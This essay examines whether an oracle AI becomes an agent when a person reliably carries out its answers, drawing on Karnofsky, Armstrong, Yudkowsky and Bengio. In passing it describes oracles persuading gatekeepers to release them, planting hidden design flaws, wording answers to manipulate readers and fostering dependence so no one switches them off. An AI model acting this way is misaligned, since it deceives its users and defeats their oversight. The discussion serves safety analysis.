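# Is a question-answering AI an agent when a person carries out its answers?

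## Oracles, agents and people who act on answers

In discussions of AI, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings, predicts the results of its possible actions, and chooses among them according to which results it prefers. Some researchers have proposed building oracles instead of agents because a machine that only answers questions leaves the decision to act to people. But people do act on answers, and when someone reliably does whatever an oracle recommends, the effects are much the same as if the oracle had acted itself. Some writers conclude that the oracle is then effectively an agent.

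A clinic manager might paste last month's appointment log into an AI system and ask how to shorten waiting times. The system suggests starting one nurse at eight instead of noon, no longer booking three patients into the same slot, and ringing patients the day before their appointments. It has no access to the staff rota or the booking software, so the manager makes the changes herself that afternoon. Two weeks later she returns with a new log and asks what to do next. She does this every time, whatever the system suggests. Something in that clinic is observing, planning and acting, but it is not obvious what to call it.

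The manager could have asked a factual question, about what is or will be the case, such as "How long will the average patient wait in March?" She could also have asked a planning question, about what to do to reach a stated goal, such as "How do we get the average wait under twenty minutes?" "How long would people wait if the nurse started at eight?" is still a factual question, because the answer is a forecast and the manager thought of the option herself. After getting a forecast, she still has to decide what to do, whereas an answer to a planning question can already include that decision.

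People ask chatbots for decisions, perhaps increasingly. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied this on personal matters, using "oracle" in a different sense from the one above, to mean an authority that people consult about their lives. It counted "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" as a request for a decision, and a request for some options as a request for strategy. The data were about 140,000 messages from December 2022 to August 2026, which 52 people donated from their chat histories. Over successive three-month periods, the share of decision requests rose (a correlation of 0.72 with time) and the share of strategy requests fell (−0.63). The sample is small, and the researchers had picked people who already used chatbots for personal questions. In a larger public collection of ChatGPT conversations, strategy requests also fell, but only requests to interpret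 and to judge rose significantly. The counts don't measure how many people followed the chatbot's advice.

### The agent's loop, and what an oracle leaves out

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, breaks a standard agent down into five steps. Here they are for a program that, unlike the manager's system, has full control of the clinic's rota and bookings:

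1. Observe. The program reads the appointment log and the arrival times.
2. Model. It builds a picture of how the clinic works: when patients turn up, how long visits take, where the queue forms.
3. Forecast. It works out what each change within its power would do to the queue.
4. Choose. It ranks those changes by how good their results are, according to its utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), and takes the best.
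5. Carry out. It rewrites the rota.

Then it observes the new queue and goes round again.

If the program has no access to the rota, step five disappears, at least in the ordinary sense, because the program only produces a paragraph of text and the manager does the rest. Whether anything else disappears depends on how the system works inside, which the word "oracle" doesn't specify. According to the reading notes *Superintelligence 15*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* allows an oracle to be either a tool with nothing agent-like about it or a rational agent that can act only by answering questions.

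An agent-like oracle can be made by giving the five-step program a text window as its only output and treating its text as suggestions. Steps one to four stay the same. In Arbital's description, the text output becomes the program's "motor channel", and the people who read it are part of the environment it optimises.

A planning oracle, in the same entry, differs at step four. It ranks plans on the assumption that people will carry them out, and takes no account of how likely they are to do so. In symbols, the ordinary agent picks the output π₀ with the highest value of

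E[U | do(π₀)]

and the planning oracle picks the one with the highest value of

E[U | do(π₀), HumansObeyPlan].

U is the score for how things turn out, do(π₀) means that the system outputs plan π₀, and E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reorganising the whole morning would cut the average wait by 20 minutes, but there is only a 3 in 10 chance that the manager would do it. Reminder calls would cut the wait by 8 minutes, and there is a 9 in 10 chance that she would make them. A plan that she ignores saves no time. The planning oracle compares 20 with 8 and recommends the reorganisation. The agent with a text window compares 0.3 × 20 = 6 with 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and recommends the calls. The agent can also raise its score by wording a plan more persuasively, whereas wording makes no difference to the planning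 oracle's score. If warmer wording raised the chance of the reorganisation from 3 in 10 to 5 in 10, its expected saving would be 10 minutes and the agent would recommend it instead.

A system that only computes probabilities and never searches for a plan is even further from the full loop. It lacks step four, and it makes forecasts about the queue without comparing what would follow from different replies. The manager can ask it as many factual questions as she likes, but she has to do the planning herself.

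A system's actuator carries out step five by turning the chosen output into a change in the world, as a motor does for a robot. In Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter *Agents and Environments*, a controller issues commands and actuators convert them into actions, which are not guaranteed to match the commands. For example, a household program that orders twelve rolls of toilet paper may not get them because the shop has run out or the price has changed. Actuators are often noisy, slow and unreliable, so a manager who sometimes misreads an instruction could still be an actuator.

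Whether the manager is an actuator depends on where the system ends. Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from the most widely used AI textbook, describes a medical diagnosis program whose actuators are its displays of questions, tests, diagnoses, treatments and referrals. It counts the hospital staff, along with the patient, as part of the program's environment. By the same reasoning, the clinic system's actuator is the screen, and the manager is part of the environment it affects. According to the actuator argument, however, a person who reliably acts on an oracle's answers is the oracle's actuator, so the oracle and the person together make up an agent. This section calls the two of them "the pair".

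### Where the oracle proposal came from

By 2008, people were periodically asking why nobody should "just have a superintelligence that answers human questions", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied to them in *Dreams of Friendliness*. *Oracle AI*, a wiki page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, credits Bostrom with the name. The standard paper, which later writers cite, is *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), published in the journal *Minds and Machines*. The same year, there was a public debate over "tool AI", software that advises its users and leaves them to act.

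*Thinking Inside the Box* starts from the concern that a superintelligent system could steer the future according to flawed goals, and that fixing those goals had proved harder than expected. An AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions" looked like a smaller problem. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains why in more detail. Confinement rules out the many escapes that would require machinery or a factory. Groups whose values are too opposed to agree on an autonomous AI's goals could still agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Builders can also add controls, such as checking a random sample of the answers or wiping the system's memory after each run.

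The authors still thought an oracle dangerous, chiefly because one with bad goals could use the text channel to persuade its keepers to release it. The companion paper's evidence is a set of informal games in which Yudkowsky played the boxed AI and others played gatekeepers, who were offered ten dollars if they kept him in. They let him out in three of the five games. Five role-plays between humans are weak evidence about machines, but they show that a person can lose control of a situation through text alone.

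Other dangers on the list don't require the oracle to escape, and they are closer to the clinic case. People might build a brilliant technology to the oracle's design and never detect a flaw it had planted. They might come to depend on the oracle so heavily that nobody dared to switch it off. The companion paper also considers limiting the oracle to answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined", but says that even then its answers could push human development in a particular direction. Each of these dangers depends on people continuing to do what the answers recommend. Still, the overall verdict in 2012 was the mild one that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

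The proposal has since returned in new forms. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose building a "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that explains data and answers queries. They raise the 2012 worry against their own design. Because answers inform what users decide and do, even an oracle "may be viewed as an agent" that interacts with the world indirectly.

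### Three claims inside "effectively an agent"

The phrase "may be viewed as" is ambiguous. Someone who calls the clinic's system effectively an agent could be making any of three claims.

One claim is that **the oracle's text counts as an action**. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a question-answering language model that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose possible actions are text. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) likewise describes an oracle as an agent with "no actions besides answering questions". Poole and Mackworth's textbook supports this usage, listing speaking and displaying information among the things agents do. It also counts a worm, a lamp and a corporation as agents. But the claim is weak because it is so easy to satisfy. Russell and Norvig note that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", but that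 this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They use "agent" as a tool for analysing systems and don't expect it to sort the world into agents and everything else. Bostrom's book gives the calculator as an example of a narrow oracle, so the same device can be called both an oracle and an agent without anyone learning anything about it.

Another claim, the one made in the actuator argument, is that **the system and the manager together behave as an agent**. This requires nothing unusual of the software. The system models, forecasts and recommends, and the manager carries out the recommendation and brings back the next log, so the two form a closed loop. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a design with the same separation, in which the predicting component stays non-agentic and the agency comes from openly written code or human procedures around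 it. The whole arrangement can therefore be an agent, at least by design, although the AI model inside it is not.

The case of the obedient manager does not fit neatly into the usual division of software into assistants and agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes assistants, which augment a decision that a human then executes, from agents, which stand in for the human within some scope. The manager executes everything, as an assistant's user does, but if she never rejects or alters a reply, she decides almost nothing beyond the goal and whether to keep asking.

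The last claim is that **the oracle itself picks its answers for their effects**. The manager's obedience does not settle this, because the claim is about how the system arrives at its output. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, a reward-maximising oracle that gets its highest reward for being released and has at least one possible output that would lead to its release. If it is intelligent enough, such an oracle gives a releasing answer whatever the question was. A milder case can be tested in the clinic by keeping the manager's question fixed, say "which plan would cut waiting most if we followed it?", and changing only how willing she is to follow each plan. If the recommendation moves from the reorganisation to the reminder calls, her likely reaction is shaping the answer. If she had asked for a plan that her staff would accept, the same switch would just be a correct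 reply.

A person and an AI can pursue a goal together even if the AI doesn't choose its answers for their effects, and an AI can choose its answers that way even if nobody acts on them. For example, a manager who does all her own planning might consult a system that only computes probabilities. The two would pursue shorter queues together, although the software never compared the effects of its replies. Another manager might read an oracle's replies and change nothing. If that oracle chose every word for its influence, it would be an agent in the strongest of these senses, even though the pair got nothing done.

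## The argument that the person becomes the AI's actuator

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked. One of his complaints was that its staff had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent, a passage that a LessWrong post reprints as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He thought an AI could be enormously capable without being an agent, and gave Google Maps as his model. It plans routes far more intelligently than he does, he wrote, but it has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. It shows him a route, and he can follow it or ignore it. The actuator argument starts from the same kind of software and reaches the opposite conclusion.

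Karnofsky had described the inside of such a tool a year earlier. In May 2011 he spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who shared the Institute's worries, and the two kept arguing by email into June. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on the dispute, Karnofsky apparently introduced the idea of tool AI that July, in a later discussion of his conversation with Tallinn, though someone had probably proposed it before. The record of the original exchange, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) released as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, includes a short program. In plainer notation, it goes like this:

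```
goal = what_the_user_wants(question)
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = goal(outcome)
    if score is the best so far, keep the action
report(kept action)
```

The first line of the program turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes. The loop predicts each action's outcome, scores it and keeps the best action so far. The data are fixed, so the program doesn't collect any on its own. The last line opens a display, like the one in Google Maps, that breaks the action into parts and shows what to expect at different times and under different assumptions. Karnofsky thought that only the predicting function needed to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

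### Changing one word

Suppose the user wants to get to the station quickly, and three routes take 41, 35 and 52 minutes. The program compares the routes one at a time, keeps the fastest so far, and displays the 35-minute route at the end. If a programmer changes the last line from "report" to "execute" and connects the program to a car's steering, the earlier lines run as before and the car takes the 35-minute route. The car also takes that route if the original program is restored and a driver makes every turn shown on her phone. By following the directions, the driver has the same effect as the edit to the last line.

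Karnofsky's own definitions of a tool and an agent differ at the same point. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 oracle paper, quotes them in *Tools versus agents*, his reply to the critique. Both systems begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. A driver who reads the summary might choose the 41-minute route because it avoids the motorway, but the summary is no use to a driver who only reads the next instruction.

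Replacing an AI's actuators with a person doesn't change its code, but it can change which plan ranks highest, because a person can abandon a plan halfway. Armstrong's example is a plan to kill everyone, one named person after another. An agent could start carrying it out. A tool whose forecasts accounted for its users' reactions would rank the plan low, because the users would become suspicious after one or two deaths and stop.

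How much this matters depends on how obedient the person is. Take Arbital's two formulas from the previous section, and write p for the probability that the clinic manager carries out plan π₀. Then:

E[U | do(π₀)] = p × E[U | do(π₀), she obeys] + (1 − p) × E[U | do(π₀), she ignores it]

The ordinary agent with a text window maximises the left side. The planning oracle maximises the first expectation on the right. If the manager carries out every plan, p is always 1, the last term disappears, and the two systems choose the same plan. In the earlier example, the agent preferred the reminder calls, at 7.2 minutes against 6, only because she would probably have ignored the reorganisation. If she carries out whichever plan she reads, the comparison is 20 minutes for the reorganisation against 8 for the calls, so the agent recommends the reorganisation too. This result assumes that the text affects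 the clinic only through the plan. The assumption fails if the reply also persuades her to buy more software that isn't part of the plan.

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He wrote that anyone who chose this design should understand "what exactly gets accomplished by having the plans routed through a human". He allowed that this might accomplish something. He thought specialists should be able to compare the risks of plans that do and don't pass through a person, but admitted he hadn't made much progress in saying precisely what a person's approval adds.

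Most of Yudkowsky's reply was about the rest of the program. Google Maps can't check every possible route, so its designers would use a search method with shortcuts, which may return a route that is only close to the best. The route you get depends on those shortcuts as well as on your destination. Yudkowsky expected the answers of an AI that solved general problems to depend in the same way on both the goal and the kinds of solution its algorithms could easily produce. If he was right, a person who names the goal and then follows the answer leaves much of the choice to the software.

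### The premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. An agent is a system that observes, predicts what its possible actions would bring about, chooses among them by their results, and has some means of putting the choice into effect.
2. An oracle that answers planning questions already does the predicting and the choosing.
3. The means can be anything that dependably turns the chosen output into the matching change in the world, whether a motor, a script or a person.
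4. Someone who reliably does what the oracle's answers recommend is dependable in this way.

This person is therefore the actuator, and the pair is an agent if one of them also does the observing. In the clinic, the manager does the observing when she brings in the appointment log.

The second premise is true of Karnofsky's program because of its loop. Five days before he sent it, he had emailed Tallinn a simpler program that prints a forecast for a single hypothetical action the user types in. That program doesn't choose anything. A user could type in every route, write down the times and take the fastest, but she would then be running the loop herself, and it would be odd to call her the software's actuator. The argument therefore covers answers to planning questions but not forecasts that a person uses in her own planning.

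Tallinn supported the third premise by pointing out that someone could replace the person with a trivial "master" program that asks the oracle a question, carries out the answer and asks again. In his example, the master keeps asking which packets of data to send over the internet in order to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Bostrom's book, then in preparation, distinguished oracles from genies, which fulfil wishes, and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Tallinn asked whether adding such a program would turn Karnofsky's tool into a genie or a sovereign. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely," because a program that only sends packets might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human.

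But this doubt is about how much the actuator can do, so it doesn't help him when the actuator is a person. Suppose the clinic manager follows the same rule as Tallinn's script, pasting in the log, applying the answer and coming back. If the oracle plus the script is an agent, it is hard to see why replacing the script with somebody who has hands, a budget and the keys to the building would make it less of one. Karnofsky also remarked that connecting a car to Google Maps as its "master" was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person, but a driver who obeys the directions makes the connection unnecessary. Yudkowsky said that AI programmers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in maps.

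Unlike a simple script, a person can refuse. A defender of the argument can reply that the fourth premise is about what the person does, and that a refusal she never makes has no effect on the clinic. This is a good reply about what she has done so far, but she might still refuse a sufficiently outrageous plan, and the premise would then fail in the case that matters most.

There are also reasons to expect people to become more obedient as the answers improve. Yudkowsky observed that if you ask the chess computer Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, the explanation is a search tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle names a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, its users can't confirm by reasoning alone that the protein will fold as promised. A laboratory could make the protein to check, but it would then be carrying out the first step of the answer. Armstrong expected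 the most effective plan to read more like a sequence of commands to type than like "cure this disease".

Asking a person also takes time. Yudkowsky noted that computers don't seek permission before reallocating memory, and that trading programs place orders within microseconds. Tallinn expected rival groups to come under pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for human interaction. Fifteen years later, *From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, still describes economic pressure to reduce human oversight as a significant driver of autonomy. None of these arguments about incentives measures how often people follow an AI's answers.

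The fourth premise does not require perfect obedience either. If the driver misses a turn, the phone finds a new route, and she still gets to the station.

### The chess classifier

A newer version of the argument distinguishes goal-directed systems from classifiers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, other things being equal. Their example is a chess-playing AI, which prefers winning to losing. They argue that a classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference.

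A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected that it would be easy to train an AI that simply classifies chess moves by quality. The commenter argued that this classifier becomes a player when people label its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications", without any change to the model.

The classifier might estimate the probability that each of the 30 legal moves in a position is strong. Most get less than 0.1, one gets 0.4 and one gets 0.7. Someone sitting at the board plays the move rated 0.7, as a person placed the stones for the Go program AlphaGo. After forty such moves, the opponent has played a game of chess against something, even if the person moving the pieces doesn't know the rules.

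The chess example works because the classifier sorts moves by strength. A strong move is one that helps you win, so the categories already contain a preference for winning. Another classifier might be trained to name the opening from the same positions just as accurately, but nobody could play chess by following it, because its answers don't rank the legal moves. Rating moves answers a planning question, unlike naming the opening, even though "How good is this move?" looks like a factual question.

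A classifier that predicts which move a beginner would make is an intermediate case. If you always played its top prediction, you would play like a beginner, with a beginner's aims and blunders. Language models are closer to this classifier than to the move-grader. The commenter made a similar point, that a language model can also be viewed as "merely" predicting the next token, or piece of text. Bengio and colleagues had already granted much of this in the same paper. They write that a model that has only learned to predict human text isn't goal-directed, but that people can use it in a goal-directed way by putting goals into the input at each step. The model then produces what a person with those goals would presumably have written. If someone does what the text recommends, the goal in the prompt affects what happens in the world, although the model was only predicting text.

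### Where the feedback and the memory are

An oracle that answers one question and keeps nothing seems importantly different from an agent because it gets no feedback on how its answer turned out. Repeated questioning can provide this feedback. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI gives stateless estimates, so nothing carries over from one query to the next. They warn that a user could still turn it into an agent, deliberately or by accident, with a system that repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carries out the answers. Feeding in new observations could also give the system situational awareness, a picture of its own position in the world. The summary on LessWrong attributes the actions to the AI, whoever carries them out. It describes the user as feeding in "the observations that follow from each of its actions", where "its" refers to the AI.

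The clinic manager does all of this with a notebook. Say the average wait is 34 minutes. The oracle recommends reminder calls, and she makes them. Two weeks later she writes that the calls cut the wait to 29 minutes but half the patients didn't pick up, and she asks what to do next. The oracle suggests text messages. It has no memory of the first conversation, but its second answer depends on the result of its first because she included that result in her question.

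This can be written out. Let f be the oracle, a fixed rule that turns questions into answers, and let mₜ be the manager's notes at visit t, with her goal at the top of the page. The answer aₜ and the notes for the next visit are

aₜ = f(mₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + aₜ + oₜ

where oₜ is what she sees after carrying out the answer, and the plus signs mean that she adds it to the page. A program that kept its own records on a disk, and ran the clinic itself, would satisfy the same two equations. They don't specify whether m is a file or a notebook. If memory and feedback are part of what makes something an agent, the pair has both, and the manager is where they are.

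The oracle can also get feedback without memory if she brings a fresh log each time but never mentions what she has already tried. It might tell her to move the nurse to eight because mornings are crowded, then back to noon because afternoons are crowded, and keep alternating for months. An ordinary chat window provides some of the missing memory, because each new message usually goes to the model together with the earlier ones in the conversation.

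There can be feedback even if she asks only once. The answer could be a plan with branches, such as making the calls for two weeks and then starting the nurse earlier if the wait is still above 25 minutes. The oracle never learns what happened, but the plan still responds to events because she checks the wait and picks the branch.

Armstrong suspected that plans would tend to bring people back anyway. Almost any plan works better if a highly intelligent system supervises it, so plans that have people return to the system for advice should score higher. The AI may have no preferences at all, he wrote, but its plans will still tend to involve using it again. A doctor schedules a follow-up appointment for a similar reason, usually for the patient's benefit. A planning oracle could recommend further consultations just by ranking plans by how well they work, without any interest in the person's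 welfare or in being consulted. Armstrong's argument depends on the oracle's forecasts covering those later consultations, and he had no experiment showing that a real system would behave this way.

The repeated questioning also restores much of what Bengio and colleagues designed their system to leave out. They divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the means of acting on the world. They argue that a system needs all three to cause the loss of human control they fear. The Scientist AI has the intelligence, but its design greatly limits the affordances and is meant to eliminate the goals. The manager supplies affordances, since she can rewrite the rota, and a goal, which is contained in her question and kept in her notes from one visit to the next. Bengio and colleagues also caution that asking the system for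 action plans could bring back some of the dangers of goal-seeking agents, even though it has no formal reward to maximise.

Their proposed safeguard is a second copy of the system, which estimates how likely a question or an answer is to cause harm and blocks it above a set threshold. This filter might stop someone building a weapon one question at a time. It would not block the clinic manager's questions, and she and the system would still form an agent together, though a harmless one.

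### A weak claim and a strong one

In 2025, a commenter on the LessWrong announcement went further than the four premises, arguing that if you do the experiments the Scientist AI suggests, or "act on any advice it gives in any way, then it's an agent". One person replied that a model's training determines what it is, and that the way people use it can't. Another suggested that the model alone might not be an agent while "the model + the way it is used" might be. A later reply restated the original comment as the claim that either nobody acts on the oracle's outputs or the oracle is just as much an agent as any other system.

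The weak claim is that an oracle and a person who acts on its answers can together be an agent. The strong claim is that any oracle whose answers anyone uses is as much an agent as any other system. The premises support the weak claim, at least when the questions are about planning and the person reliably follows the answers. To reach the strong claim, a defender would also have to include forecasts, count any use of an answer as carrying it out, call the oracle an agent in its own right, and deny that agency comes in degrees. Someone who asks whether it will rain and then takes an umbrella has used an answer, but she decided for herself that staying dry was worth carrying the umbrella. The person who restated the strong claim also rejected it, arguing that an oracle chooses its answers by a standard such as truth, whatever the listener means to do with them.

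Some of the other comments take a position in between. One argued that it is easy to turn an oracle into an agent by accident, as soon as a consistent causal process leads from its outputs to the world, even without feedback. Another conceded that an oracle is probably fine if its answers reach the world through some random process, but pointed out that people tend to use answers in very obvious ways. They ask what code to put into a robot, and then they put it in. In this case the robot's motors are actuators in the ordinary sense, and the person only transfers the code from the oracle to the robot. This version replaces "any use" with "consistent use", which is close to the fourth premise, and it is much easier to defend than the strong claim.

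Bengio and colleagues accept the weak claim when they describe how a user could turn their system into an agent. This carries some weight because they are trying to build an AI that isn't one. They are more guarded about the oracle by itself. They allow that it can be seen as an agent, but say its influence on users would be concerning if it had real-world goals, and they designed theirs to have none.

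Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* puts it more bluntly. It accepts that high intelligence can in theory be separated from agency, but adds that an oracle interacting with a persistent world is an agent "with reduced controllability and action-bandwidth". Calling the oracle itself an agent goes beyond the weak claim in one respect, but "reduced" is hard to square with the strong claim. Controllability is roughly how far a system can steer the world into a chosen state, and bandwidth is how much it can do in a given time. The clinic manager comes back every two weeks, while a program in control of the bookings could revise them every minute, or 20,160 times between her visits.

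Neither the reduction in bandwidth nor the reduction in controllability is fixed. An oracle with a million readers can have a great deal of bandwidth even if each reader is slow. A navigation app, for example, can send a whole motorway's traffic down the same side street. A single obedient reader can restore much of the controllability but less of the bandwidth, because she still has to read the answer, walk to the front desk and move the appointments.

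## The reply that the goals come from the person

The clinic manager gives the oracle a goal as well as an appointment log. She wants shorter waits, so she asks for a plan to achieve them. A manager with a grudge could ask the same software how to keep patients waiting for an hour, and an oracle with no goals of its own would answer him just as competently. A defender of oracles can therefore admit that an obedient person carries out the answers and still deny that the oracle has become an agent, on the grounds that only the manager wants anything and she was already an agent before she bought the software.

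### Hands without preferences

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists affordances and goal-directedness among its three pillars of agency, and distinguishing them makes the reply more precise. A clinic oracle on its own can only display text. Once a manager follows every recommendation, its text can move a nurse's shift or cancel a morning's appointments, so her obedience greatly enlarges the oracle's affordances.

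Her obedience doesn't have the same effect on goal-directedness. Bengio and colleagues write that an agent's preference "breaks an a priori symmetry" between outcomes. Before anyone sets a goal, short waits and long waits are two possible states of a clinic, and knowing a lot about clinics doesn't favour either. On their account, having a goal is a capacity to choose arbitrarily between that goal and its negation.

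A small change in training can introduce a preference. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a classifier that puts twice as much weight on one class as on another. An email filter that counts a missed scam as two mistakes and a blocked invoice as one will block more invoices than a filter that counts each as one mistake. The manager's obedience does not change the oracle in this way. The oracle will still help the manager with the grudge, so the obedience gives it a way to act but no preferences. The pair has a goal because the manager has one, so the reply is compatible with the weak claim that an oracle and a person can together be an agent.

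In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) takes a similar position. She rejects both the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent because it can make decisions by itself and the view of AI as a collaborator. She prefers to see AI as a tool that a person uses to reach an outcome that follows from "the person's own goals and purposes". She reserves the word "agent" for something that acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct, which she thinks machines currently can't do.

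Under a definition that demanding, the oracle isn't an agent whether an obedient manager carries out its answers or a cable connects it directly to the booking software. The definition excludes today's self-driving cars as well as today's oracles, so we can't use it to determine what difference the person makes. Margaryan's position is also partly a recommendation that AI should stay firmly under human control. Whether a particular manager keeps it there depends on what the manager does.

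Margaryan quotes the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined people setting the goals, formulating the hypotheses, determining the criteria and performing the evaluations while computers did the routine work. The obedient manager only sets the goals, and the oracle comes up with the options and compares them. Margaryan warns that people may become dependent on their tools and on the logic built into them, and this seems to be happening to the manager.

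Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* applied this reply to the design of AI systems. Drexler argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task on request, without needing a single system that pursues its own long-run goals. A clinic manager might decide to ask one service to forecast arrivals, another to draft rotas and another to estimate what each rota would cost. She would keep more of the jobs Licklider gave to people, provided that she didn't simply pass each service's output to the next and carry out the final result.

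### Planning for someone else's goal

An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, an ability to plan and the means to carry out a plan, and these needn't all come from the same place. In the clinic, the manager provides the goal and the means, and the oracle provides the planning. The understanding comes from both, since she supplies the log and the oracle supplies general knowledge of how queues behave.

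An executor carries out goals set by someone who has died, but is still plainly an agent. So the reply can't rest only on the fact that someone else supplied the goal. It also needs the premise that the planner has no other goals that could affect the plan. An executor, for example, might sell the house to a friend for too little, and the law imposes duties on executors partly because they have interests of their own.

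The idea of a planner that works only towards someone else's goal is coherent. A security consultant can work out the best way to rob a bank without wanting the money. She temporarily sets her own aims aside, whereas the hoped-for oracle would have none. In practice, however, developers who train a system to plan well across many subjects may also give it goals by accident, or a company may add some deliberately.

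### Bengio's policy and whose goal it serves

Yoshua Bengio now proposes to build an agent out of a system with no goals. Bengio, scientific director of LawZero, the non-profit developing the Scientist AI, described the plan in an April 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He starts with a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. The interviewer, Wiblin, compares it in his summary to a weather model, which has no goals for the weather. Users can then ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both their own goal and a safety goal. Asking this about many actions produces a policy, a rule for choosing what to do.

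In its simplest form, the policy picks the action a with the highest value of

P(G and S | do(a), x)

where G is the statement that the user's goal comes about, S is the statement that the safety goal does, and x is the context, such as the appointment log. Suppose the manager's goal is an average wait under twenty minutes, and the safety goal is that no urgent patient waits longer than before. The numbers here are invented. Reminder calls have a 0.3 chance of achieving both, and reorganising the morning has a 0.6 chance. Turning away everyone without an appointment has a 0.95 chance of hitting the manager's target but only a 0.1 chance of achieving both goals, because some of those people are urgent cases. The policy picks the reorganisation.

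If the manager with the grudge replaces G with "the average wait is over an hour", the same predictor can score the same three actions for him without retraining. This is good evidence for the reply, because nothing in the predictor favours short waits, just as nothing in Karnofsky's Google Maps favours the station.

But someone other than the manager probably wrote S. A manager who cared only about the average would have turned people away, and the policy doesn't let her. It serves her goal within limits that a developer or a regulator has set. Most people would welcome those limits, but they mean that "the person" whose goals count may be several people, some of whom never see the clinic.

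Bengio's guarantees have a similar limit. He told Wiblin that they concern what an AI might do on its own because of goals nobody intended, and do not stop bad people from using it for bad purposes. He also pointed out that someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove the safeguard or tell the system to fend for itself. The goal would then have come from a person, but the system would hardly be a tool in Margaryan's sense.

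A goal can also come from another machine. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal supplied by another AI agent in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Those systems were already agents, so the incident doesn't refute the reply about an oracle and a clinic manager. But it means that G in the formula need not be a human's goal, even though its slot is labeled "user".

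Wiblin told Bengio that critics had once complained that people could easily turn his oracle into an agent by asking it about actions and choosing the one with the best odds. Bengio agreed that he meant to do something like this while keeping the predictor safe. His main worry was that a separately trained policy might over-optimise and find actions for which the safety estimate is wrong, much as users find prompts that get round a chatbot's rules. He would therefore use one neural network for both the policy and the safety estimates, and train it so that the policy doesn't optimise hard where the estimates are uncertain.

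Nobody has yet shown that this works in a large system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues' formal paper from that summer, argues that the predictor is safe and leaves the design of a full agent for later.

The formula also doesn't supply the actions it ranks, so something has to propose them. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agentic scaffold (code around the model that pursues a task) proposes deploying a software patch, and the predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't explain why the scaffold proposed that patch out of all the patches someone could write.

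### What the request leaves open

The strongest objection to this reply is that a goal seldom determines a plan. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky makes this point about Google Maps, arguing that the answer depends on what "the AI finds easy to invent" as well as on the person's goal.

One search method that he mentioned, weighted A\*, guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best. In the earlier example, the best route to the station took 35 minutes. If the factor is 1.2, the program may return any route that takes up to 42 minutes, including the 41-minute one. The driver's request for a quick way to the station is the same whichever route the program returns, and the details of the search determine which road she takes.

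Better forecasts wouldn't remove the problem. Yudkowsky noted that a computer can work out exactly what any sequence of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, yet nobody could compute the shortest solution for every position. Likewise, a perfect predictor could predict what each plan for clinics would do, but there may be far too many plans to ask about.

A small version of the clinic shows how much the planner might be deciding. Suppose the manager faces ten yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the nurse starts at eight, whether to stop triple-booking and whether to ring patients the day before. Every combination is workable, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans. Suppose that 64 of them would bring the average wait under twenty minutes. Her request rules out the rest, and the planner recommends one of the 64. Counting in binary choices, each of which halves the number of plans left:

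log₂(1,024 ÷ 64) = 4 choices settled by the request

log₂(64) = 6 choices settled by the planner

The manager's request halves the number of plans four times, from 1,024 to 64, and the oracle has to halve it six more times to reach a single plan. Her request may rule out hundreds of combinations without fixing whether the nurse starts at eight, so this doesn't mean that she makes four particular decisions and the oracle makes the other six.

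The six remaining choices may matter a great deal to the people in the clinic. One of the 64 plans might have the receptionist work through lunch, another might close the walk-in hour that homeless patients use, and a third might cost £9,000. The manager's request didn't mention lunch, walk-in patients or money. She could truthfully say that the goal was hers, but the receptionist might reasonably ask who chose to take away her lunch break.

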